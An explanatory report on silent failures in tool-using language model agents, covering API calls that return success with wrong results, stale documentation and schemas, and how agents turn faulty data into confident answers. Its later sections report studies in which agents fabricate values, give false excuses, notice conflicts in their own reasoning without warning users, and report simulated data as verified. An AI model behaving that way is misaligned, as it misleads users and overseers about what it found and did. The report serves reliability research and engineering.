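# Silent failures in language model systems that use tools, retrieval and user data

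## How these systems work and what dashboards measure

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Many companies now connect one to programming interfaces (APIs) for orders and payments, searchable indexes of company documents, and stored records about each user. The model can then look up information and make changes. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or executing financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

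These systems can fail loudly or silently. A loud failure produces a signal that ordinary monitoring catches, such as an error code, a timeout or a crash. In a silent failure, the content or effect is wrong, for example when a customer gets a false answer or somebody else's data, but status codes, latency and error rates look normal.

### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that they have returned headphones they ordered 40 days ago and asks when the $80 refund will arrive.

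The message goes first to the harness, the ordinary code around the model. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next output. At this point the context contains the shop's instructions, a description of each available tool, the earlier conversation and the new message. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole context each time.

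1. The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it asks for the customer's record. The harness runs the call against the customer database and adds the result to the context.
2. The model asks for the refund policy. This step is retrieval: software searches an index of the shop's documents and places the best matches in the context. The index holds copies, as fresh as the last indexing run.
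3. The model compares the order date with the policy and writes a call to the refund API, with the order number and the amount. The API responds with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and the word "accepted".
4. The model writes a reply promising $80 within five working days. The reply contains no tool call, so the harness sends it to the customer and stops.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until it answers. Answering one customer message took four model calls and three tool calls. The trace is the ordered record of all seven calls, with their inputs and outputs.

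Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, developer documentation for a standard that connects models to tools, separates two kinds of error. A protocol error is a failed message that the model does not receive. A tool error is a successful message containing an error flag, and the model does receive it. The Model Context Protocol specification classifies API failures, invalid inputs and broken business rules as tool errors. This is a sensible design, since a model that receives "date is in the past" can correct the date and try again. But a monitor that counts only failed messages will count a refused refund as a success.

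### What the dashboard records

Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends four "golden signals" for any user-facing service: latency, traffic, errors and saturation. Most teams add a health check, a small request sent periodically to confirm that the server responds. Engineers usually track latency by percentile because an average can obscure slow requests. In the chapter's example, a service with a mean latency of 100 milliseconds can easily take five seconds on 1% of its requests. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, helps reveal those slow requests.

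| Signal | What it records | What it can reveal | The refund request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time per request, by percentile | A slow or hung model, tool or database | 6 seconds, as usual |
| Traffic | Requests per second | Surges, loops, an outage upstream | Normal for the hour |
| Errors | Share of requests that fail | Crashes, refused calls, rate limits | Seven calls, no errors |
| Saturation | How full the scarcest resource is | Exhaustion on its way | 40% of quota |
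| Health check | Whether a server answers a probe | A dead or hung process | Passing |

Now suppose that the shop cut its return window from 60 days to 30 in March and nobody reran the indexing job. Suppose also that "accepted" meant only that the refund had entered a queue, and that the payment system rejected it an hour later. The last column of the table does not change. Searching an old document takes as long as searching a new one, and the outdated policy matches the query well because it is about refunds. The API still responded promptly, and the model still wrote a polite reply.

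So the customer has a written promise of a refund that they were not entitled to and will never receive. The two faults also make each other harder to detect. An audit of refunds paid outside the policy would find nothing, because no money left the account.

Monitoring theory already covers silent failures. Google counts a 200 response with the wrong content as a failed request, and adds that only end-to-end tests can detect one. Such failures are harder to count in practice. A load balancer can count 500s (the code for a server error) without any information about the service's purpose, but someone has to define a correct refund before anyone can count the wrong ones.

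Tools made for language models close part of the gap, because they store the trace. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) still finds a gap between the two kinds of record. One shows an HTTP 200 and the other a logged 256-token response, but neither measures whether the agent is still reliable. Someone has to read the logs one by one. Even that might fail in the refund case, because the trace contains a refund policy, an order within the policy's window and the word "accepted", which are all consistent with each other. To find the faults, a reader would need today's policy and the payment ledger, which are not in the trace.

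### What latency and error metrics do catch

Standard dashboards are still useful because loud failures are common and dashboards detect them well. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from the monitoring vendor's own customers, found that 5% of model calls returned an error in February 2026. Exceeded rate limits, the caps that model providers put on usage, caused 60% of those errors. In March the error rate was 2%, and rate limits caused almost a third of the errors, or nearly 8.4 million. Ordinary metrics also show when an agent is stuck in a loop, because call counts rise and requests run long. A cap on calls or tokens stops the loop.

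*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. One alert it reproduces fires when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, and the attached diagnostics led to an expired credential. Among the high-severity incidents, 49.8% were degraded performance and 35.7% were failed deployments, which such alerts are meant to catch. The remaining 14.5% were "invalid inference", in which the service returned a bad result without an error.

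That last figure probably underestimates how often silent failures happen, since an incident database contains only what somebody noticed. Chen and colleagues also found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Immaturity explains some of the difference, as 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. The monitors for AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for the other services.

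Silent failures sometimes affect ordinary metrics. In March 2026 Anthropic changed the harness of its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the API and the servers running the model were unaffected. Users' complaints exposed the bug. Clearing the reasoning each turn also made the system reprocess text it would normally have reused from a cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A chart of cache use might have shown that something had changed, but not that the answers had got worse.

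### Gray failure, and what fluent text adds to it

Cloud engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and argued that subtle faults, rather than clean crashes, cause most cloud incidents. Their model has an "observer", the part of a system that gathers evidence about its health, and "apps", the programs or people that use the system. Gray failure occurs when at least one app detects a fault and the observer detects none.

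One of their cases involved virtual machines that had lost their network connection, for instance through a driver bug. The failure detector relied on heartbeats, regular "still alive" messages, which reached it through software on the host computer. Because that path didn't use the broken network, the heartbeats kept arriving, and no repair began until a customer complained. Seven years later, Li and Huang (2024) were still presenting case studies from Azure in their conference talk *Gray Failure*.

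The refund example only partly fits the gray failure model, with the dashboard as the observer and the customer as the app. At first, the customer is satisfied with the pleasant reply and the dashboard shows no problem, a combination that Huang and colleagues' two-by-two table classifies as no failure. The case becomes gray failure a week later, when the customer checks a bank balance. The affected Azure customers, by contrast, could see that their machine did not work.

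An ordinary program often stops on bad input. For example, code that expects a number but receives a sentence raises an exception, and the error count goes up. A language model given the same sentence usually produces an answer from it.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a silent failure in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. A malformed character cut a request short, and the receiving software rejected it with HTTP error 400. A logging function then wrote the error text into the same channel as the data. The next model, which was instructed to find themes across the day's notes, received the error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models). The assistant delivered this to its user as a routine digest, and every test still passed. Wu calls such behaviour "fail-plausible". It differs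 from gray failure in that the user receives a false signal rather than none.

This evidence is limited. Wu studied a single system, which Wu also built and runs, and included only incidents with a silent phase, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Only four of the 22 incidents were fabrications of this kind, and in one of those a fallback script, not a model, presented leftover headings as a weekly review. The largest group, with eight incidents, consisted of skipped operational steps and diagnostic tools that had stopped working. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up on the same system, reports a similar balance, with 16 of 24 incidents leaving no faulty text for a user to read.

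Models also recover from bad input, which can hide a fault. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's models. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The company's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this partly to how often the model recovers well from isolated mistakes.

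### Sorting failures by layer and detectability

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) classifies failures in gateways. A gateway is a program that sits between an application and several model providers, routes each request and enforces limits. The paper sorts each failure by the layer where it starts and by whether it is loud or silent, that is, whether standard monitoring would register it.

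| Layer | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Network and transport | One blocking call stalls all other requests | |
| Streaming protocol | | Separate tool calls merge into one |
| Session state | | Simultaneous requests overwrite conversation turns |
| Model behaviour | | |
| Governance and cost | A request counter never resets; a retry storm | |

The retry storm was a loud failure because it immediately produced many error codes. A provider had a brief outage, 100 agents all retried at the same fixed interval, and each wave of retries hit the provider's rate limit again.

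When a model requests several tools together, their arguments arrive in fragments, and a number on each fragment identifies the call it belongs to. In one case, a faulty gateway numbered every fragment zero, so the receiving program joined the arguments of separate calls into one garbled string and saved it to the conversation history. An error appeared only on the next turn, and it led the developers to look for a network problem.

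The classification is useful as vocabulary, but its evidence is thin. Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent, but only two of their five entries are silent. They also dropped severity as a separate axis because, they argue, detectability almost entirely determines it, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The leaking request counter is a loud failure, yet it locked users out until someone reset it by hand. They write that no layer is exclusively loud or exclusively silent, but in their grid every layer with an entry has only loud failures or only silent ones. Both work for Metriqual, which sells a gateway and lists quality monitoring among the features of its *One API. Every LLM*, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that status codes are not enough.

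Whether a fault is loud or silent also depends on which checks are in place. If the shop compared every promised refund with the payment ledger, the missing $80 would raise an alarm the same day. The grid's five layers cover the path between application and model, so neither of the shop's faults has an obvious row. The outdated policy was in a document index, and the refund was lost downstream of an API that had returned success.

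## Tool calls that return success and a wrong answer

The shop's refund API accepted a request that the payment system later rejected. A search API can fail sooner, by returning a wrong response. Suppose an agent searches a database of professionals for vice presidents at mid-sized companies and receives an empty list with status 200. The database may hold no such people, or the server may have compared an unrecognised search term with its own labels and found no match. The response can be identical in both cases, so the harness has no error to catch and the response gives the model no way to distinguish them.

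### Four calls to one endpoint

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports four searches on one commercial people-search endpoint, an API address that handles one kind of request. The searches differed only in how two filters were written. All four returned status 200 with no error message.

| Call | Company size | Seniority | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | vp | 28,417 |
| 2 | 51,200 | vice_president | 0 |
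| 3 | 51-200 | vp | 160,884 |
| 4 | (left out) | vp | 160,884 |

Call 1 used the vendor's notation, in which "vp" means vice president and "51,200" means 51 to 200 employees. It found 28,417 people. Call 2 replaced "vp" with "vice_president" and found none. An agent that trusts the second result will tell the user that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

In call 3 the range has a hyphen, as most people would write it, and the count rises to 160,884. The error becomes apparent only in call 4, which leaves out company size and returns exactly the same number, because the server had ignored the range in call 3. If call 1 is right, about 82% of the people in call 3's results work at companies outside the range. Li and colleagues consider this the more dangerous failure, since a careful reader might question an empty result but has little reason to question a full one.

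### The differential probe and the four modes

The comparison between calls 3 and 4 is the basis of the study's method, the differential probe. For each parameter (an input such as seniority), the probe sends three kinds of call:

1. a base call that leaves the parameter out;
2. the base call plus a valid value;
3. the base call plus an altered value, such as a synonym or a different format.

The study then compares the altered call with the valid one by the number of results and the identities of the first five rows. If these match, the server interpreted the variant correctly and there is no fault. An error message counts as a visible failure. The study treats the remaining cases as silent failures and sorts them into modes.

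| Mode | What happens | What the probe sees |
|---|---|---|
| Silent empty | The server finds no match for a value it does not recognise | The altered call returns nothing, though the valid call returns rows |
| Silent drop | The server ignores the filter | The altered call matches the base call |
| Silent coercion | The server reads the value as some other value | The altered call returns rows, but matches neither of the others |
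| Semantic downgrade | The model weakens the request to fit the documented options | Nothing unusual |

Call 2 is a silent empty, and call 3 is a silent drop. If a server treated "51-200" as "51 or more", that would be silent coercion.

The semantic downgrade came from a car-search endpoint whose documentation describes one parameter as "Vehicle condition: used or new." The endpoint also accepts "cpo", for certified pre-owned, but the documentation doesn't mention it. When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 calls and got back 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. The server did what the call requested. The mistake happened when the model translated the user's question into a call, and the probe doesn't cover that step because it only tests how a server treats the calls it receives.

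Live databases complicate the comparison. One search returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042 two calls later, so the researchers sent every base call twice and allowed for small differences. They also excluded any parameter whose valid value did not change the results, because they could not have detected the tool dropping it. One vendor returned status 400, the code for a bad request, when requests came too often, so they repeated each call that got this status before counting it as a genuine error. Li and colleagues do not claim to have invented this way of comparing related outputs, which software testers call metamorphic testing and have long used when they lack a known right answer.

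### Rules that software can enforce

An API's documentation usually includes a machine-readable schema and a one-sentence description for readers. The schema gives each parameter a type and sometimes a list of allowed values (an enumeration, or enum), a format or a numeric range. A program can reject a call that breaks a rule in the schema, but it cannot enforce a rule that appears only in the description.

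Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API documents. Only 7.5% had an enum, and only 15.2% had any rule that software could check. 29.4% had no description either. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one rule appeared in prose but not in the schema.

Many parameters, such as a free-text search box, need no list of allowed values, so these figures do not measure how many parameters are faulty. The gap behind call 2, a fixed set of allowed values mentioned only in the prose description, affected 0.3% of the public parameters and 2.4% of those on Monid, a service that gives agents access to many vendors' APIs through one account. The researchers suggest that programs generate many public schemas from source code, where the list of values already exists, while people write the descriptions for agents by hand. If so, the gap is more common in the interfaces that agents use.

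They then tested live endpoints from 27 vendors through Monid, with 219 altered calls on 71 parameters. The altered call produced an honest error in all 111 cases where the schema contained a checkable rule, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 where the rule existed only in prose. In the remaining calls, the server handled the variant correctly. The paper's breakdown by vendor adds up to 64 silent failures and 18 honest errors, apparently because it includes some unstable endpoints that the main analysis excludes. The silent failure rate is similar either way.

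Monid checks each request against the schema before passing it on, and its validator produced 110 of the 111 errors. The vendors never received those 110 requests, so the 111 of 111 result mostly confirms that the validator enforces the rules written into the schema. How the vendors would have handled those requests is unknown. The 44 of 61 result is more informative because those requests passed validation and the vendors then mishandled them.

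The validator's error messages were also more useful. All 113 of Monid's rejections named the faulty parameter and listed its allowed values, which gives a model what it needs to correct the call. The 14 rejections by vendors contained only the words "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

The authors disclose an affiliation with the company that runs Monid. They point out that the results reflect poorly on the vendors behind the service, but the results also reflect well on the service itself, because its validator separates the reported errors from the silent ones.

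The sample is also not random. It covers read-only endpoints on Monid that cost at most two cents per call and for which the researchers could construct a valid request. Valid requests are easier to construct when the schema lists the allowed values, so the selection correlates with what they were studying. The probe also cannot distinguish a filter that happens to make no difference from one that the server always ignores. The 42 parameters excluded for this reason may include real silent drops, which would bias the results in the opposite direction.

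### What twelve models did, and what users heard

The same study gave ordinary questions to twelve models from eight families and ran their calls against live endpoints. One parameter, a person's department, had the description "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", which gave only one of the eighteen terms the server accepted. All 88 attempts to set this parameter failed silently. The models tended to send reasonable words like "engineering", which this endpoint does not use.

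The models did much better when the documentation's prose listed every accepted value. On two such parameters, only 9 of 178 attempts failed. For a question about people with a "verified" email address, for instance, the models sent the vendor's term, "valid", all 23 times. Undocumented values don't always cause failures either. Another vendor's endpoint listed no values for its language parameter and returned nothing for full language names, but every model sent standard codes such as "en" and "fr" without being told to. The danger arises when a vendor uses its own terms and the documentation doesn't list them all.

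The researchers let the models read the real responses and try again, for up to four turns, to see what reached the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with zero rows.

- In 11 of the 94 (12%), the model retried with a different value.
- None of those retries found the right one.
- In 41% the model told the user, wrongly, that no such people existed. In 28% it did so without any hedge.
- In 12% it invented a figure.

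One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Another was five to seven million, a figure the tool had not returned. The models did not deny that these people existed when the tool returned real rows, so the empty results caused the denials.

The retries failed because the models tried synonyms. To find information security staff, one model tried "information security", "security" and then "cybersecurity", and got zero results each time because the accepted label was "it". Another model removed the filter and received 42,619,384 unfiltered rows, so its attempted fix caused a silent drop.

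The 12% detection rate is a strict measure because it counts only retries. Most of the answers were hedged, and one included the correct diagnosis, that the department filter might need a different value, but the user can do very little with that because they can't see the filter. The agent experiments covered only three vendors, and several of the models, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.1, are well behind the best models of late 2026. A newer model might retry more cleverly, though it would still have to guess that the vendor files information security staff under "it".

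### Fifteen public research APIs

A separate team, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), found the same faults without going through an aggregator. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, their paper on a set of run-time checks called SilentGuard, they tested 15 public research APIs. They sent each one an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and the same query with two or three plausible but wrong filter names. For example, on the gene database of NCBI, a US biomedical library, they wrote "organism=human" where the API expects "human[orgn]" inside the search text.

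Ten of the 15 ignored at least one wrong name and returned exactly the unfiltered count, with status 200 and no warning.

| API | Contents | Count with the wrong filter name | Correct count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | Drug-like molecules | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB | Proteins | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| GitHub search | Software projects | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3.2 |
| iNaturalist | Wildlife sightings | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

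The most inflated count is probably the least dangerous, because a chemist who expects a few thousand molecules will notice that 2.9 million is wrong. Few people would question 18,185 sightings.

Three of the APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. When a request exceeded the page limit, six of the 14 that the team could test returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. An agent that counts those records gets a number that is too low. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault.

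This shows that well-known services behave this way, but not how often agents run into the problem, because the researchers chose the wrong names themselves. To test the consequences, Dip and colleagues gave agents counting tasks on nine of the APIs. With correct documentation, seven open-weight models answered 92.1% of the tasks correctly. When one filter name in the documentation was slightly wrong, the same models gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time. Three GPT-5.6 models did better but were wrong in 57.8% of runs.

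Ignoring unknown input is often a deliberate choice. HL7, which publishes the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, recommends that servers ignore search parameters they do not recognise or support, partly because software between the client and server may add parameters that the client cannot control. A client can request strict handling, which asks the server to return an error instead, but the standard does not require the server to comply. A server can therefore drop a filter and report success while still following the standard.

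### When tools change after deployment

The experiment with wrong documentation matters because documentation goes out of date. Most evidence on this comes from tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 of these servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

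Removing a tool usually causes a loud failure, but other changes do not. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined 1,197 changes to tool schemas across successive releases of 39 servers, and 580 of the changes left every old call valid. Keeping old calls valid is good practice for compatibility, but it also means that validators won't reject an old call that now does something else.

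*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server, which can create a code repository given only a name. Version 1.4 makes the repository private by default, and version 1.3 makes it public. Suppose a model reads the description from version 1.4, correctly leaves out the privacy setting and waits for a person to approve the call. If an operator rolls the server back to 1.3 in the meantime, the approved call requests a public repository and succeeds. Kim and Kang reproduced this with the real releases and a local recorder in place of GitHub.

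The schemas of those two versions differed, but a tool's behavior can also change without any relevant change to its schema. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database tool, let a particular call change the database, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. A team that compared the two schemas would have found no relevant difference.

Pinning a server's version does not fully prevent its tools' responses from changing. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools over eleven weeks with every server's version pinned, and the responses of seven tools changed. Three of the seven belonged to a weather service, whose responses are supposed to change. Another three worded their error messages differently after a reinstall at the same version numbers, because the pins did not cover the library that writes those messages. The seventh tool recommends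 pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its responses drifted steadily away from the originals and by day 55 had reached the maximum distance on the study's scale. The cause was in the service behind the tool, which no version pin controls. The changed recommendations were not necessarily worse.

Tool descriptions can also be wrong without any recent update. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code, and it flagged 9.93% as inconsistent. In one case, the description said the tool provided weather forecasts, but the code fetched exchange rates. They name stale documentation as one cause, along with careless writing and deliberate deception, but do not estimate how many of the inconsistencies it explains.

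The public MCP registry offers little help in tracking any of this. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found that none of 72,606 version records contained tool definitions. Of the 8,900 servers with several versions, 40.6% had changed a description or a destination while keeping the same identifiers. That count includes every rewritten description, even an improved one. A narrower group of 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name.

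These studies show that tools change often and that a change can silently reverse what a call does. None of them measures how many wrong answers such changes cause in production.

### What a schema fix removes and what it leaves

The easiest repair is to move the rules from prose into the schema. When Li and colleagues turned the department vocabulary into an enum, silent failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. With an enum, the model reads the list and chooses from it, and a validator rejects anything else. The validator was rarely needed, as only 3 of 395 calls used a value outside the list. The same repair reduced semantic downgrades on the car-search endpoint from 23 of 179 to 0 of 176.

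The 0 of 89 counts calls that the probe classifies as silent failures. It doesn't measure whether the model chose the right department. This vendor has no label for engineering, so a model that must pick from the list can choose "it" and get plenty of rows about a different group of people from the one the user asked about. For that question, the enum may have replaced a silent empty with a semantic downgrade. An incomplete enum would be worse, because it would block legal values that the model might otherwise have guessed.

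Strict schemas also helped on the public research APIs, cutting wrong answers from 89.8% to 28.6% in the tests by Dip and colleagues with wrong documentation. But NCBI, UniProt, Europe PMC and arXiv accept filters inside a single query string, which a schema treats as ordinary text. A validator therefore can't detect that a query uses "organism" where the API expects "[orgn]".

The schema must also be correct. In another test, the documentation for iNaturalist gave the right name for a date filter but the wrong date format. The API ignored the date, and agents were wrong in 97.1% of runs. Rejecting undocumented parameter names had no effect because the name was valid. A schema with the correct format would have caught the error, but one copied from the documentation would have required agents to use the wrong format.

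| Fault | What an enforced schema does |
|---|---|
| A value outside the vocabulary | Rejects it, if the enum is complete |
| A range or date in the wrong format | Rejects it, if the stated format is correct |
| A page size over the limit | Rejects it, if the schema states the limit |
| A misnamed filter | Rejects it, if the validator refuses undeclared names |
| No allowed value fits the user's request | Nothing |
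| A wrong filter inside a query string | Nothing |
| New behaviour behind an unchanged schema | Nothing |

Rejecting undeclared parameters is a separate setting, and teams cannot assume that it is on. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five endpoints through Monid, one rejected it and four ignored it.

When a server drops a filter from a valid request, the response can show the omission. HL7's *Release 5 Ballot*, a draft of its health-data standard, requires servers to return the search parameters they actually used and applications to check them where necessary. In the people-search example, such a field would have listed "vp" but no company size. The harness could have compared that with the request and raised an error before the model read any rows.

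## How models turn faulty results into confident answers

If no check stops a faulty result, it enters the context, and the model can detect the problem only from the result's content. In one run, an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool that reads the sales table returned half the rows without an error. The agent correctly added the rows it received and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The right answer was $48,750.

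In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data as soon as it receives it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases an answer on it. Similarly, the people-search agents that Li and colleagues tested read an empty list and told users that no such people existed.

### The RetryRealistic experiment

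Kaynar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built RetryRealistic, a test environment where agents use real files with real permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and a second route to it in case the first tool fails. The environment injects one of nine faults into the first call that matches a target. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on about half of retries, and the other six faults persist.

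The researchers did 2,100 runs with a planned fault across four agents, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge model then compared each final answer with the known correct answer. It labelled an answer "honest failure" if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, and "fabricated" if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. "Fabricated" therefore includes correct sums of incomplete data as well as invented numbers.

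| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
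| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Agents fabricated most often, at a rate of 38.3%, when a tool returned partial data, usually a truncated result. That rate is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. For example, it cannot shorten a result that has only one row. When the operating system denied permission, agents rarely completed the task but usually reported the failure.

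Different faults affected different tools and tasks, so the researchers also ran a controlled version that varied only the content of the faulty result. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, about 20% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. An explicit denial did not help Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, much. Its rate was only four percentage points lower than with partial data.

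On persistent faults, agents that retried the same failing call three or more times fabricated least, in 7.0% of runs, and failed honestly in 82.2%. Agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7%. These figures suggest that agents don't fabricate because they have used up their steps retrying a broken call.

But this doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest. Partial data produces no visible error, so almost all runs with partial data fall into the low-retry group. Without them, that group's fabrication rate would be about 15%. On permission and login errors, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. There is better evidence for silent ingestion in the runs where agents received partial or malformed data. They repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

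### Error messages against wrong values

Silent ingestion suggests that agents respond to error messages more than to implausible content. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured this directly by having six models work through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems such as a file store and a travel booking service. In most trials, the test software injected a single fault. Three of the four fault types gave an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. The fourth let the call succeed but altered the result, such as by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

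A judge model then read what the agent wrote after the call and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault.

| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result, no fault | 26.8% |

Scores for the three explicit errors were within a point of each other, although the errors call for different responses. The 58.8% overstates how well the agents detected problems, because they also reported problems in about a quarter of trials where nothing was wrong. But an agent that detected a problem without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

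The altered values had little effect on what the agents did to the simulated systems. Runs with a wrong value reached the same final state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. A wrong value that the agent reads but doesn't act on changes only what the agent tells the user, so a test that compares final states can miss the error.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even larger difference when results were plainly unusable. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance and made the tool fail every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if it fabricated a value or gave a false excuse, such as a policy that didn't exist. The model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success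 and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". The count includes replies that only repeat the unusable text, such as a balance of "#Zx!!", which would mislead few people.

Truncation was the least dangerous silent fault in this test, at 3.5%, but the most dangerous in RetryRealistic. This is because Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the one value the user wanted, so the model had nothing to report, while truncated responses in RetryRealistic still contained rows that the agent could add up.

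Agents also miss plainly visible evidence. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) asked five agents for India's current population and had the tool return the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three presented that figure as current. Across the test suite, one Gemini agent passed all 40 scenarios that involved tool errors but only 19 of the 40 that involved stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and describe the result as a hypothesis.

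### Models that detect the problem and don't mention it

Some models detect that a result is wrong and use it anyway. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with false results from web search, a second model that summarised documents and a program that ran code. The false content reached the final answer in 68.0% of search runs, 40.1% of summary runs and 35.5% of code runs.

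Trusting a search engine over a model's memory is often reasonable, so questions that a model answers correctly without any tool are more informative. False search results replaced the right answer in 56.4% of those cases. For example, every model correctly answered without search that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey named Albert II when given the altered results.

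Yang and colleagues then read the reasoning of two Qwen models in code runs where the final answer contained the wrong number. A conflict appeared in the reasoning in 87.9% of these runs for one model and 96.0% for the other, and the correct number appeared in 73.0% and 64.2%. Yet across search and code runs for all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers with false content included a warning to the user. Muse gave most of those warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

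Simple classifiers trained on three models' internal activations could also separate correct from corrupted code results almost perfectly. So the activations contained information about the fault that did not reach the user.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same behaviour in longer tasks. In 68 runs that went wrong, the agent's inputs or messages contained evidence against its mistake before the mistake became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in seven runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on as before. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

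### How the wording and position of an error change the response

Models can be far more likely to adopt a faulty result from a tool than the same result from a user. When Yang and colleagues supplied corrupted code results through a tool, six models adopted them in 40.2% of runs, compared with 1.8% when the user supplied the same results. The two setups also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the source of the results may not explain the whole gap.

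*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) varied the position of error messages more systematically, in tests on 13 open models. An agent should usually retry after a temporary error, correct the call after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after a refusal. When a temporary error appeared in its usual place, the tool result, five of the first six models tested retried in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers deleted the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, those five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors.

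However, this change made Llama 3.1 8B keep calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Adding "Do not call any tool again." never stopped it in 60 cases, but a new user message placed after the failed call stopped it in 59 of 60. The researchers therefore kept the failed call in the conversation and put the error and a sentence of advice in a new user message.

In one test, a data service refused access to a coding agent. With ordinary error messages, the agent still wrote a results file in two of six runs with Qwen3 8B and three of six with Qwen3 32B, and it must have made up the contents. With the new error format, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs and wrote no file. This is a large difference, though it comes from very few runs.

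The new format made no measurable difference to final states on Kraishan's tasks, even for explicit errors. It cannot help with a wrong value because there is no error message to move. Its advice to retry can also be dangerous, since a payment request may time out after the payment has gone through, and a retry could then charge the customer twice.

Several teams tried adding instructions to the prompt instead:

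- Sethi and colleagues required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" about the tool result before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.
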